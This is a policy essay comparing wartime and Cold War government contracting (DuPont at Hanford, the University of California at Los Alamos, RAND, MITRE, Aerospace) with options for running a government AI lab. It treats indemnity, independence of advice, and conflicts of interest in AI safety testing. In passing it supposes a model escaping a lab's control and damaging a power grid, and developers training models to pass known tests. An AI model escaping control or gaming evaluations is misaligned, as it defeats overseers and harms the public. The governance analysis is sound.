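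The contract's weakness was that it gave the operator little reason to press for spending the sponsor had not asked for. The sponsor wanted plutonium, the operator was protected from future claims, and secrecy kept people living nearby from objecting. This left nobody to argue for addressing problems that would become serious only after the war or after the operator had left. Later contracts tied part of the operator's pay to its performance, but a yearly rating is also a poor way to detect harm that takes decades to appear.

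### Who would pay for an AI accident?

Congress turned the indemnity into a lasting system with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Owners of commercial reactors had to buy private insurance, and the government promised to cover further damage up to a limit. The act also allowed the government to indemnify the contractors at its own nuclear sites. In 1988 Congress made that indemnity compulsory and let the Department of Energy fine contractors that break nuclear safety rules, which restores some of the pressure to operate safely that an indemnity removes. Congress has since extended the act to 2065.

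Price-Anderson covers only nuclear accidents. It would not indemnify a company running an AI lab at a DOE site if a model escaped the lab's control and damaged a power grid. The closest existing law is Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, which lets the Defense Department and some other agencies indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks in work for the national defence. The sponsor would probably have to ask Congress for any broader indemnity.

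Groves's reasons for doing without insurers apply fairly well to the worst AI accidents. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely they are or how far the damage would spread, and a stolen or escaped model could cause harm years later. If the government orders dangerous work and keeps it secret, it should compensate the victims. But the operator should bear some of the risk too. A better arrangement than Hanford's would make the operator pay the first part of any loss and face fines for breaking safety rules, with the government covering the rest. The government would also need approval rights like those it and the university held over DuPont's designs, so that it could stop decisions whose losses it would have to cover.

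An indemnity would also be harder to apply to AI than it was to plutonium. All the plutonium came from the government's reactors, so any accident clearly arose from the government's program. An AI company might run one model in the government's lab and sell a closely related one to the public. If someone used one of them to attack a hospital, the company would have an incentive to attribute the attack to the model covered by the indemnity. The contract would have to limit the indemnity to work that the sponsor had ordered, and the lab would need records that showed which model was involved.

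### Would an AI company work for a dollar?

DuPont continued to work for a token fee after the war. In 1950 the government asked the company to build and run new reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, and Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that it accepted the same terms, including the one-dollar fee and the surrender of patents. Greenewalt, by then the company's president, had asked for full responsibility for the plant and a letter from President Truman confirming its importance to national security. DuPont ran the site at cost plus a dollar a year until April 1989, according to the guide to Hagley's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*.

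Still, DuPont gave up less than an AI company would, since it had no plutonium business of its own to neglect. An AI company would be lending the government the scarce researchers and engineers who build its main products. Each month they spent in the lab could put the company further behind its competitors, and repaying their salaries would not make up for that.

A firm might accept even a one-dollar fee if it expected to learn something it could use elsewhere, so a sponsor should be wary of such an offer. Having the firm give up patents would not be enough protection, because much of an AI company's competitive advantage is unpatented know-how that its staff would take back with them. DuPont kept its plutonium work in a separate division, and an AI company could do the same, but the separation would weaken whenever someone changed jobs.

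General Electric is therefore the closer precedent for an AI company. It wanted a future in the field, and the government helped it get one. A sponsor hiring such a company would probably do better to pay an ordinary fee and restrict the benefits the company may take away than to accept free work without accounting for their value.

### Which AI work resembles running a plant?

The computing side of frontier AI is quite like Hanford. It requires building large data centres, securing enough electricity and cooling, and keeping many thousands of chips working together while some fail. The operator can set targets for these tasks, test equipment before relying on it, and build in spare capacity. DuPont's practice of freezing one part of the design so that work could begin on the next would also suit a data centre, where the power supply and buildings take longer to change than the software.

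Designing and training a frontier model is much less like DuPont's work at Hanford. Hanford's engineers had a fixed product, and chemists could measure whether they had made it. Developers of a frontier model keep changing the training method as they learn, and they may discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. They can also usually stop a training run and go back to an earlier saved version, which DuPont could not do with a reactor, so large margins are less valuable in training. DuPont's kind of caution matters more for steps that nobody can undo, such as releasing the weights or connecting a poorly understood model to the internet.

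A sponsor could therefore have an industrial operator run the data centre and another organisation do the research, much as the Army used both DuPont and Chicago. The work would be harder to divide than it was at Hanford. Chicago could give DuPont a reactor concept and then mostly review the engineers' work, whereas AI researchers need the machines every day and often redesign the software that runs on them. The two operators would argue over computing time and who was to blame for a failed run, and the sponsor would need someone with Groves's authority and enough knowledge of AI to settle these disputes.

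## Choosing a university operator: the University of California at Los Alamos

The Army hired DuPont for skills the government lacked, but it hired the University of California mainly because the physicists it needed did not want to work for the Army. During 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theorist at the university's Berkeley campus, and John Manley, an experimentalist, tried to coordinate bomb research at universities across the country by travelling and writing letters. They soon concluded that the researchers had to work in one place. Groves chose Oppenheimer to direct the new lab at Los Alamos and planned to run it like a military unit, with the scientists as officers.

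Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists Oppenheimer badly wanted, balked at joining a military laboratory. In the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943), Groves and James Conant, one of the heads of the government's wartime research, set out a compromise. Civilians would do the early experiments under a contract between the War Department and the university. The staff would become officers only when large, dangerous experiments began, no earlier than January 1944, and nobody would have to accept a commission.

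When Bacher agreed to head the experimental physics division, he also handed in his resignation, effective the day the Army took over the lab, according to the anniversary article *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*. The Army never took over, although Groves had not given up the idea. A takeover would have driven away Bacher and probably others just as the lab needed to expand to develop a harder bomb design. Civilian scientists could choose their jobs, and most of the good ones already had war work.

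Seidel (1992), in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*, calls the contract an afterthought, because Groves and Oppenheimer had already chosen the site, the equipment and many of the staff when they met with the university in February 1943. Robert Underhill, secretary of the university's governing board, the Regents, negotiated for the university. He was told that the project would never have more than 250 people or spend over $7.5 million a year, but not what it was for. According to *Insuring the Bomb* (2012), the university did not know which state the lab was in when it first agreed to manage it. Its president, Robert Sproul, once guessed in public that the goal was a death ray.

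The university hired and paid the staff, bought supplies and arranged insurance. Only Oppenheimer, the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence and a few other professors understood the work, so the university had to trust them to judge whether it was proper.

### Groves, Oppenheimer and the missing university

A Military Policy Committee of senior scientists and officers controlled the mission, and Groves was responsible for carrying out its decisions. Oppenheimer ran the scientific work and had to reach the committee's goals as early as possible. He was also responsible for secrecy among the civilians and their families, and the guards enforced whatever secrecy precautions he thought necessary. A separate commanding officer, who reported to Groves, was in charge of the soldiers, the housing and the fences.

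The university had nobody at the site whose authority compared with Oppenheimer's or the commander's. When outside experts reviewed the research programme in May 1943, they reported to Groves and Conant, according to *Oversight committee formed as Lab begins research*. Groves picked Oppenheimer as director although Lawrence, the university's most powerful scientist, wanted someone else. After the war, Groves appointed the next director without consulting the university.

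This arrangement worked very well for its purpose. Los Alamos had two kinds of bomb ready 26 months after it opened. The sponsor and the director deserve the credit for that speed. The university, as operator, was an employer that scientists would accept, and it ran the office that paid the bills.

The university also meant to give up the contract. Sproul told the Regents that he would be glad to be rid of "bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico". Underhill repeatedly gave notice that the contract would end, but the new Atomic Energy Commission kept asking for more time. In Seidel's account, the university changed its position because Lawrence wanted a new particle accelerator, the Bevatron. He needed $9.6 million from the commission and faced a rival bid from the Brookhaven laboratory. Underhill advised Sproul that the Regents might cooperate if doing so helped Lawrence get the money, as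 long as everyone understood that the university was "simply lending a name". Lawrence got his accelerator, and in 1952 the university took on a second weapons lab, at Livermore in California.

University presidents later described managing the labs as a public service. This was true but incomplete, because the university had also received non-monetary benefits in return, much as General Electric had at Hanford.

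### Did the university attract better scientists?

The wartime evidence shows that physicists wanted a civilian employer, but not that it had to be the University of California, or even a university. Robert Wilson's team at Princeton signed up together because the government had cancelled its project, leaving the team with nothing to do. Other recruits were continuing work they had begun elsewhere, and Oppenheimer's persuasion also mattered a good deal.

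In peacetime the university could offer more. Lab staff were legally its employees and belonged to its pension plan, to which DOE contributed at the same rate as for the rest of the university, according to the University of California Office of the President's *Issues Resolution Memo No. 27.3.1* (2007). They could publish unclassified research with few restrictions. The University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the Special Committee of the Academic Senate* (1989) found that every employee who asked to meet the committee favoured keeping the university as operator. They praised the campus-like atmosphere and the benefits, and thought the university stopped DOE from "reaching in".

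People who volunteer for such interviews are not a random sample, and the lab was less independent of government than the interviewees suggested. DOE had to approve the salaries of some 3,500 staff who earned $60,000 or more. Lab scientists had no tenure, and DOE and the Pentagon set their priorities. Professors could collaborate at Los Alamos, but visitors needed an escort in its secure facilities. Work in those facilities took up three quarters of the lab's budget, although only about a quarter of the budget paid for classified work.

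The 1989 committee also interviewed outsiders who knew several national laboratories. None could name an organisation that would do better than the university, but several thought others would do just as well. Oak Ridge National Laboratory supports their view. According to the University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the University Committee on Research Policy* (1996), a private company ran Oak Ridge, yet almost half the faculty in departments such as physics and chemistry at the nearby University of Tennessee collaborated with its researchers. The report also noted that staff surveys at Los Alamos in 1992, 1994 and 1995, while the university ran the laboratory, had found little confidence in senior management.

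University operation probably helped Los Alamos recruit, mostly through good pensions, freedom to publish and some protection from the sponsor. Another nonprofit could offer those too. The university's name may also have helped, but nobody seems to have measured its effect.

### Did it produce independent advice?

David Saxon and David Gardner, the university's presidents from 1975 to 1992, defended the contracts. They argued that elected leaders decided whether the country needed nuclear weapons, while the university kept the labs intellectually free, which allowed the labs to give Congress and the president unbiased advice. Pelfrey (2018), in *History's Coils*, describes this argument as one of the university's two main justifications, along with public service.

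The serving director of Los Alamos and one of his predecessors disagreed over banning nuclear tests. In 1978 the director of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which supported a ban, visited both labs. According to the *F.A.S. Public Interest Report* (1978), Norris Bradbury, a retired director of Los Alamos, favoured a complete ban and dismissed the claim that weapons needed test explosions to prove their reliability. Harold Agnew, the serving director, opposed a ban. He had written to a congressman that the most important reason to keep testing was to preserve the ability to design weapons. In the same letter he conceded that, with enough money and materials, the existing stockpile could be maintained without nuclear tests for at least ten years, twice as long as the proposed ban.

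FAS chose quotations that suited its campaign, but the letter is hard to dismiss. Agnew may well have been sincere, but he was advising on a treaty that would have taken away much of his lab's work, and working for a university didn't remove that conflict of interest.

The charge came back under President Reagan. Synapse (2017), the student newspaper of the San Francisco campus, reprinted an account of press reports that lab officials had systematically lobbied Congress against limits on testing. Kiernan reported in *Weapons Researchers* that a university panel found no evidence for a narrower accusation, that scientists were deliberately designing weapons that would need constant testing. But William Frazer, a senior vice president of the university, told the 1989 committee that the labs were "inherently not going to give a balanced view". He did think the university connection allowed staff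 a wider range of opinion than they would otherwise have had.

Individual dissenters fared poorly. Livermore demoted Roy Woodruff, who had criticised the physicist Edward Teller's part in the "Star Wars" missile defence debate. Hugh DeWitt, another critic, lost his security clearance over an article based on material already in the Congressional Record. The 1996 committee found little evidence that the university had protected either man. In 1988 the energy secretary told a Livermore audience that scientists should not take opposite sides in public if doing so would damage the lab, and the university was slow to respond.

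The university could still have provided independence by having its own experts review what the labs told Washington, but neither the university nor DOE wanted that. Gardner found it "inconceivable" that the university should advise the government to choose one weapons system over another. DOE had warned in 1981 against exposing its contractor's duties to "the crucible of public debate". The claim of independence therefore rested on the good character of the lab directors, whose budgets depended on the advice they gave.

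### The absentee landlord

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, the Academic Senate, which represents the university's professors, set up a committee led by the political scientist Paul Zinner. Its 1970 report called the university's management of the labs "nominal", the Regents' role "largely ornamental", and the university itself a "benevolent absentee landlord". All but one of the members still wanted the university to stay on as operator, with much stronger control and closer ties between the labs and the campuses. They were more troubled by its failure to lead the labs than by its sponsorship of weapons research. The dissenter, a geophysicist, thought nuclear weapons work was unfit for a university.

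The university opened up its searches for directors and created a scientific advisory committee, but the 1972 contract hardly changed. By 1977 Saxon was under pressure from Governor Jerry Brown and from a Berkeley protest group that wanted to convert the labs to civilian research, so he appointed another committee, under William Gerberding. In 1978 it recommended a board of overseers, made up of Regents, professors and others, that would examine all the labs' programmes and publish regular reports. The committee recommended this even though, as FAS noted, its eight members included an assistant director from each lab. DOE opposed the board, Congress renamed both labs "national laboratories", and the university gave up the idea.

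Critics usually cite these two reviews as evidence, and rightly. But the Gerberding episode also shows that the university was not wholly to blame for failing to oversee the lab, because the sponsor had blocked the most serious attempt to do so.

Protests continued outside the committees, including a large demonstration at Livermore in 1982. By 1989, seven of the eight members of the Academic Senate's next committee had found that running the labs did not meet their criteria for appropriate public service, and six wanted the university to phase out the contracts. The faculty voted on that proposal in 1990, with a turnout of 45%.

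| Year | Proposal | Faculty vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | End the relationship with the labs | 43% for, 57% against |
| 1970 | Keep it, with the Zinner committee's changes | 74% for, 26% against |
| 1990 | Phase out management of the labs | 64.4% for, 35.6% against |
| 1996 | Continue managing the labs | 61% for, 39% against |
| 2004 | Continue managing the labs | About three to one in favour |

In 1990 every campus voted for the phase-out, but the chair of the Academic Council, the Senate's executive body, reported the result to the Regents as 28% for, 15% against and 57% "other", which must have been mostly people who hadn't voted. The Regents renewed the contracts.

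Faculty opinion had reversed by 1996, even though the Senate's own research committee found that year that running the labs still failed, on balance, the 1989 criteria for public service. The committee asked for campus debates and a ballot on phasing out the contracts, but did not itself call for withdrawal. The end of the Cold War is the most likely reason for the change in opinion. A new contract in 1992 had also provided money for joint research between the campuses and the labs, which gave more professors a stake in the labs. In 2004 supporters mainly cited research opportunities, the quality of the unclassified science and service to the nation. But only about a quarter of the faculty supported sharing management with an industrial partner.

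Even a nominal role took a lot of administrators' time. In the late 1980s the president spent two weeks a year on the labs, and the senior vice president for academic affairs spent up to a fifth of their time on them. More than 20 university offices dealt with the labs. The government paid an allowance of about $12 million a year. Administration used $2.4 million of it, and the state of California kept over half of the rest.

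The university eventually supervised more closely. The 1992 contract tied its fee to measured performance, and a large council of outside experts graded the labs' science, usually as excellent or outstanding. The council's chair, Sidney Drell, told the Regents to treat the numerical ratings with some scepticism. The 1996 committee had the more basic worry that the president's office had filled its oversight posts with people from the labs, who expected to return there.

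### What changed after 2006

After a series of security and management failures, Congress required DOE to open the contracts to competition. A for-profit consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over Los Alamos in June 2006, and a similar one took over Livermore in 2007.

Staff began leaving before the new operator arrived. In the summer of 2005 the Daily Nexus, a student newspaper, reported that 178 Los Alamos employees had announced their retirement that fiscal year and another 298 retirements were pending. Together these could raise retirements by 90% over the previous year, when 3.1% of the workforce had retired. Much of the staff's anxiety was about pensions. According to CWA's *'Brain Drain' at Los Alamos Lab Endangers National Security*, a statement from the union suing over the change, employees had to stop building up their university pensions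 if they wanted jobs with the new company. The Los Alamos National Laboratory's *TCP1 FAQs* explain that the replacement plan could not be identical to the university's because private pensions fall under a different law.

These figures are good evidence that staff valued the university's pension. They are much weaker evidence about company management, which hadn't started yet, and some of the people who left would have retired a year or two later anyway.

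The best evidence on what followed is the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). Its committee visited Los Alamos, Livermore and a third weapons lab, Sandia, and held open sessions without management present at Los Alamos and Livermore. Employees had complained that morale was falling and that the science would decline too. The committee found real frustration, but people who described poor morale were mostly talking about the transition or later layoffs at Livermore. Staff remained strongly committed to their work.

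The committee also could not trace most of the frustrations to the new contracts, which contained very little about how to manage science. It put more blame on what it called a "broken" relationship between the labs and NNSA, DOE's weapons arm. Officials were prescribing how to do technical work as well as what to achieve. Approval procedures had become so burdensome that they discouraged experiments, and Congress had split the weapons budget into so many restricted categories that the labs had lost much of their freedom to fund research. Sandia had the same troubles, although the University of California had never run it.

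The new contracts cost significantly more. The increase came from fees, pension obligations and, at Los Alamos, New Mexico taxes that the lab now had to pay.

This evidence is weaker than it looks for either side of the argument. The committee studied the conditions for good science rather than the science itself, and the university was still a partner in both consortia. A 2003 DOE review had also found that the earlier management failures did not harm Los Alamos's research. It seems safe to say that replacing a university with a company-led group caused a painful transition and higher costs, and that nobody has shown a collapse in scientific quality. How the sponsor behaved probably mattered more than who the operator was.

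### What a university could offer an AI lab

A university would be most useful as the operator of a lab that tests AI models or applies them to science. Because a university doesn't sell frontier models, rival companies might show it things they wouldn't show one another, provided the sponsor checked its professors' ties to those companies. It could also be a respectable employer that lets researchers publish, which may matter to people who are uneasy about working for the military or an AI company, though it could not match the pay at the top companies.

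An AI lab would need to plan for publication from the start. The 1996 committee found that joint work with professors flourished where labs kept classified programmes physically separate, and struggled where classified and open work were mixed. An AI lab could put its open research in a separate building with its own computers, and keep model weights and classified tests in a secured area. It could then publish research on how to test models in journals, even if it had to withhold some of the results.

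A university would find it harder to train a frontier model. Size alone is no obstacle, since the University of California's two weapons labs employed 16,000 people by 1989 at government expense. But the university supplied the employment terms for labs that had their own expertise. No comparable lab exists from which a university could run a frontier training effort, and few universities have experience with computing on that scale. Speed would depend on giving one director the authority that Oppenheimer had, which in practice means keeping the university's committees out of daily decisions. Security would also favor limiting the university's involvement, but a university cannot oversee secret work it knows little about, and learning more would require giving more of its officers access.

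Campus opposition would probably return if the lab worked on weapons or surveillance, or if it operated largely in secret. Judging by the 2004 poll, a commercial partner could provoke it as well. Students and professors would also have a more personal stake in an AI lab than in a nuclear weapons lab, because people in every department use AI and many fear its effect on their own work. The Regents' response in 1990 suggests that a faculty vote would not close the lab, but opposition could still take up university leaders' time and make the university a less reliable partner each time the contract came up for renewal.

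A sponsor that wants honest advice should not rely on the university's name to get it. The director of a lab built to train ever larger models would be in Agnew's position if Congress asked whether to limit training. The contract could give staff a protected right to brief Congress, let an outside panel hear appeals when a critic loses a clearance, and assign the question of limits to people whose budgets don't depend on the answer. The university should also have to accept real oversight duties, using reviewers who don't come from the lab or hope to work there, and the sponsor would have to let them do their job.

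A separate corporation could also have kept the labs under a civilian employer without burdening a campus. Two members of the 1989 committee suggested moving the labs into such a corporation within the university's legal structure. Ten years earlier, DOE's advisers had recommended keeping the university, but said that if the department ever had to replace it, it should first consider an independent nonprofit corporation with its own board.

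## Creating an independent nonprofit: RAND, MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation

By the time DOE's advisers suggested an independent nonprofit for the weapons labs, the Air Force had been using such corporations for about 30 years. Its problem, unlike the one at Los Alamos, was that many of the people best able to give it the technical advice it needed on aircraft, missiles and air defence worked for companies that hoped to sell it equipment. RAND, MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation all began as ways to get expert advice from people with no interest in selling that equipment.

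### RAND leaves Douglas Aircraft

At the end of the Second World War, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, commander of the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep some wartime scientists working on long-range military questions. *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of Congress, describes how Arnold's service narrowed its choices at a conference in October 1945. The service thought that civil-service pay would not attract a strong group, that scientists would be reluctant to work directly for the military, and that a university probably would not want such a secret project. Attaching the project to an existing company would at least give it a good start.

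The company was Douglas Aircraft, which received a $10 million contract in March 1946 to study intercontinental air warfare and recommend the best techniques for it. Arnold's son had married the daughter of its president, Donald Douglas, whom Arnold knew well. Project RAND was productive from the beginning, and two months after the contract a team of about 50 analysts issued a preliminary design for a satellite.

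Other aircraft makers distrusted the project, even though RAND gave subcontracts to some of them, including Boeing and Northrop. RAND was advising the Air Force on what to develop, and Douglas would compete to build it. Douglas was unhappy too, because it believed that officials were so anxious to look fair that they were denying it contracts it would otherwise have won. RAND moved to its own offices in Santa Monica in May 1947, but Douglas still owned it.

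The remedy was to change the owner, and in May 1948 RAND became a California nonprofit corporation with its own board and start-up money from the Ford Foundation. The Air Force signed a contract with the new corporation that November, and the roughly 300 Douglas employees on the project transferred to it. Under RAND's charter, if the corporation closed, the Ford Foundation would direct its remaining assets to scientific, educational and charitable purposes, so neither Douglas nor the Air Force would get them.

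RAND guarded its neutrality so carefully that it became less useful to its sponsor. It refused to do analysis that might lead to a particular firm winning a contract, and a 1952 Air Force study argued that RAND was isolating itself from real weapons development. Aerospace and MITRE later did such analysis routinely.

Independence from Douglas also did not protect RAND from the Air Force. RAND did not support the service's case for the B-70 bomber, and its 1961 budget initially fell by half, to $7 million. The money was back by the time the Defense Department's budget reached Congress, but relations with the Air Force stayed poor for years.

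RAND found more than a dozen other customers, and the Air Force contract shrank from 95% of RAND's budget to 68%. This made it harder for the Air Force to punish RAND, but the Air Force now resented that RAND was also working for its superior, the Office of the Secretary of Defense. It had thought of RAND as something like its lawyer. In 1963 perhaps 900 of RAND's 1,100 employees worked on Air Force projects. Ten years later about 400 of 1,000 did.

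### MITRE takes over SAGE

MITRE began with work that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to give up. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, founded in 1951, had developed SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), an air-defence system that used computers to connect radars and control centres with new interceptor weapons. By 1958 the main task was to put SAGE into operation, which meant years of making equipment from many suppliers work together. MIT considered this a distraction from the laboratory's scientific mission.

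The Air Force lacked the expertise to do the engineering work itself. It did not want to hire a for-profit company, because a company that decided how the parts of SAGE fitted together could favour parts that it sold. A year earlier, the RAND division that trained SAGE's operators had grown to twice the size of the rest of RAND and become a separate corporation. The original plan was for a for-profit company, but the Air Force had insisted on a nonprofit then too. For the engineering work, Lincoln's Computer Systems Division became the core of another nonprofit, MITRE.

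This separation was easier than RAND's because MIT had no products to protect and was glad to give up the work. The difficulty came later, when MITRE, which had been created for one system, needed other work. It started working on air traffic control for the Federal Aviation Administration in 1959 and on NASA's mission control centres in 1966. After ceilings on its defence work took effect, its board changed its charter in 1968 to allow work outside the federal government as well. By 1975 civilian projects took up 37% of its professional staff's time.

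Critics accused the centres that diversified this way of "poaching" other people's business. In 1976 the Pentagon decided to make MITRE's main defence operation a separate FFRDC and restrict it to defence work. MITRE had no shareholders and no hardware to sell, but it had jobs to preserve, so it still had a stake in how much work the government gave it.

### Aerospace replaces Ramo-Wooldridge

In February 1954 an Air Force committee reported that the United States could have an intercontinental missile by 1960. The Air Force hired a different company to build each major subsystem of its missiles. It then needed someone to make the subsystems fit together, settle design compromises between the builders and supervise the tests. It gave this job, called systems engineering, to a young company named Ramo-Wooldridge, along with access to government plans and the builders' private technical data.

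The Air Force saw the danger, and its contract with Ramo-Wooldridge barred the company from supplying hardware for the missile programme. But the ban did not cover Thompson Products, a car and aircraft parts supplier that had financed Ramo-Wooldridge. In 1958 the two merged to form TRW, and the missile team, by then called the Space Technologies Laboratory, became a wholly owned subsidiary. TRW could now sell hardware to a programme that its subsidiary was directing, and the subsidiary had seen the designs of TRW's competitors.

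The engineering went well, and both Atlas and Thor missiles flew successfully before the end of 1957, well ahead of the committee's forecast. The Office of Technology Assessment describes the conflicts of interest at Douglas and TRW as potential, and gives no example of either company slanting its advice. Suspicion alone was still a practical problem, because the work required rival companies to hand over their secrets.

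After investigations in both houses of Congress, a House subcommittee recommended in September 1959 that the laboratory become a nonprofit like RAND. TRW refused to give it up, so the Air Force asked a group of private citizens to organise a new corporation. The Aerospace Corporation was formed on 3 June 1960 with a board but no staff or buildings. Within days it had a contract and a $5 million advance from the Air Force.

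Six months later, Aerospace had more than 1,700 employees. Three quarters of them came from TRW's laboratory, which also sold Aerospace its first buildings and worked for it as a subcontractor during the handover. In effect, the Air Force hired much of the same team under a different owner. This kept the missile programme going, but it also made the new adviser rely for a time on the company it had replaced.

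Aerospace had no contracts with the companies building the missiles, so they had no obligation to listen to it. To solve this, the Air Force added "enabling clauses" to each builder's contract, according to Jensen's *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer*. These clauses required the company to attend meetings, supply technical information and accept technical direction from Aerospace. When that direction would change a contract, for example by altering a specification, the Air Force and Aerospace issued a numbered written directive. Aerospace could therefore guide the work without being able to commit the government's money.

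Aerospace promised to protect the builders' private data as a prudent company would protect its own, but warned them that it would give the data to the government if required. A company that found this inadequate could negotiate a special agreement. Employees in sensitive positions regularly disclosed their outside interests. Jensen wrote that industry and the government had both received these policies well, but Jensen was Aerospace's general counsel and so not a neutral judge.

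### The rule against selling what you specify

The principle behind these arrangements is that an organisation that advises on a system, or writes its specifications, should not build or sell it. A review led by President Kennedy's budget director, David Bell, stated the principle in general terms. The Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report, treated it as already widely accepted that a firm with a contract for technical advice should not seek another to develop or supply any major item on which it had advised. The same conflict of interest could arise if the adviser wanted to supply only a key component.

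The Bell Report distinguished this from the problem of an official or consultant with a private stake in a decision. An engineer who owns no shares and takes no bribes may still work for a company that will profit if the specification suits its products. Replacing that engineer would not help, because the replacement would have the same employer. The rules therefore use the term "organizational conflict of interest."

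According to the Bureau of the Budget, the managers of nonprofits, too, have "necessarily a strong interest in the continuation and success of such institutions". MITRE's later search for work bears this out.

The review tentatively concluded that a research organisation like RAND should be free to work for many clients, because its value lay in its detachment. It suggested that an engineering organisation like Aerospace, which acted as one client's agent, should probably stick to that client for the time being. A body that tests AI models would need to be as detached as RAND in its judgements, but it can only see inside companies' models if a powerful sponsor backs it, as the Air Force backed Aerospace.

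The Bell Report also recommended that agencies write codes of conduct for organisations as well as individuals. Progress was slow, and Congress's auditors titled their 1969 review *Need for Improved Guidelines in Contracting for Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors*. A 1984 White House policy letter required FFRDCs to be free from organizational conflicts of interest, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation adopted the requirement in 1990.

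Today's ban on FFRDCs competing is stricter than the old hardware ban in one way, since it applies whether or not the FFRDC has advised on the work. But it doesn't cover the FFRDC's parent organization, and the same gap made the hardware ban ineffective at TRW. The Defense Department closes most of that gap by insisting on nonprofit operators. Other agencies can accept an FFRDC that is a separate unit of a company, so they must rely on the more general requirement that FFRDCs be free of conflicts of interest.

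The Air Force's experience with Melpar, a maker of test equipment, suggests that a separate unit within a company may not be enough. The Air Force had hired an independent firm, Corvey Engineering, to analyse new weapons, and Melpar then bought the firm. Melpar tried to keep the analysts physically and organisationally apart from its other business, but other companies and the Air Force's own research command still objected. By July 1958, less than a year after Melpar received the contract, RAND had helped turn the core of the group into another nonprofit, Analytic Services.

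### Objections to the nonprofit remedy

In 1961, within a year of Aerospace's founding, the House Appropriations Committee found its salaries excessive, its overheads too high and its planned staff too large, and limited its funding. The committee thought that contracts with nonprofits were to a considerable extent "merely a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales". Companies also complained that such engineering organisations meddled and poached their scarce technical staff.

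In 1964 and 1965 another House subcommittee examined Aerospace's fee, buildings, salaries, moving costs and sick leave. Congress then required Aerospace to get congressional approval before buying any property, and in the 1970s one new building took two years to approve. The subcommittee did not try to judge Aerospace's technical work, so its hearings are poor evidence of whether the Air Force was getting good advice. They do suggest a weakness in this kind of nonprofit. With one customer and no competitors, it has no market price for its services, so Congress ends up arguing over individual expenses.

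The fee was easy to criticise because a nonprofit has no shareholders to pay. The Bureau of the Budget thought the word "fee" misleading but defended the payment. The money helped an organisation through gaps between contracts and let its staff do some research they chose themselves. Good scientists would not stay without that freedom. Both reasons are sound, but neither determines how large the fee should be, and the Bell Report left that to bargaining.

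Dependence on one customer is a more serious objection, and the Army provided the clearest example. In 1961 it wanted to remove Ellis Johnson, the director of its Operations Research Office, but Johns Hopkins University, which ran the office, refused. The Army and the university agreed to end the contract, and the Army moved the staff and research programme, without Johnson, to a new nonprofit called the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC). One senior employee joked that the initials stood for "Relax and Cooperate". With the Army as its only customer, the new corporation was in a much weaker position than the university to refuse such a demand.

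The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, claimed in 2012 that private companies could do systems engineering at least as well as FFRDCs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the association accepted that the government had often preferred FFRDCs before the 1990s to avoid conflicts of interest, but said a 2009 law on weapons purchasing had produced a sizeable number of companies without such conflicts.

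The association's members would gain from taking over this work, but the claim is plausible. A company that sells only advice can satisfy the rule as well as a nonprofit can. One reason for caution is that companies change hands. Corvey was independent until Melpar bought it, and the conflict at Ramo-Wooldridge became much worse when it merged with its backer. Nonprofits are harder to acquire, although RAC sold itself to a private company after the Army stopped supporting it as an FFRDC.

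In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that all five of the Defense Department's study and analysis centres had conflict-of-interest policies in line with federal rules. A centre with a good written policy can still give biased advice. FFRDC supporters can cite the finding, but it does not address the association's claim, which was about systems engineering. Systems engineering has also received much of the money. Aerospace and MITRE accounted for about 57% of the department's FFRDC funding in fiscal year 1995, according to GAO.

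For AI, the association's argument matters most when a sponsor is deciding whether to create an FFRDC. If a competent testing company already existed that sold no models and did not depend on developers for its income, the sponsor would struggle to show that it needed a new FFRDC. It could instead hire the company under a contract that would end if the company were sold to a developer.

### A developer that helps write safety tests

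Suppose a federal agency asks an AI company to help design the safety tests that a model must pass before the government will use it. The company also sells its models to the same agency. It would have the same kind of conflict of interest that TRW had in 1958.

Even honest engineers at the company could produce tests that favour it, because they would tend to think of failures they had met in their own models, many of which they would already have fixed. The company would also know what the tests contained before its rivals did, and could train its next model to pass them. If it also helped run the tests, it might learn where competing models were weak.

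Under the Bell Report's standard, the company would have to choose between advising on the tests and selling the models that had to pass them. Most developers would presumably keep selling models, and the government would lose advice from some of the people who know most about how models fail.

The agency could recover much of that knowledge without creating a new organisation. Several developers could propose tests and comment on one another's, and officials or an independent body would make the final choice. This should work for tests that the government can publish, but it works badly for tests that have to stay secret, either because they contain dangerous information about weapons or because developers could train their models to pass them. For those, the agency might want to move a developer's testing team into an independent nonprofit.

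| What to separate | What the nonprofit would need | What could still tie it to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Permanent employees with no promise of their old jobs back | Shared habits, friendships and hopes of returning |
| Equity | No shares in any developer, and no board members chosen by the parent | Shares that departing staff cannot easily sell |
| Model access | The same right to examine every developer's models | The parent's knowledge of how it trained its models |
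| Funding | Start-up money and a long contract from the sponsor | Free or discounted computing and model use |

Borrowing the staff would be quicker than transferring them, but the conflict would remain. The Institute for Defense Analyses, another nonprofit that advised the Pentagon, was criticized in the early 1960s for using employees on loan from industry. The parent might also refuse to give up its team, as TRW did. The sponsor could still recruit people one at a time, which is how Aerospace hired most of its staff, but a developer could outbid it for the best people.

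Equity would probably be harder to handle than it was in 1960. AI researchers may hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares, and anyone who kept those shares would gain whenever the company's model passed a test. If the shares are not publicly traded, selling them may require the parent company's consent, which would give it some say over who could leave and when. The sponsor would need to settle the terms of sale before the transfer and keep anyone who still held shares away from tests of that company's models.

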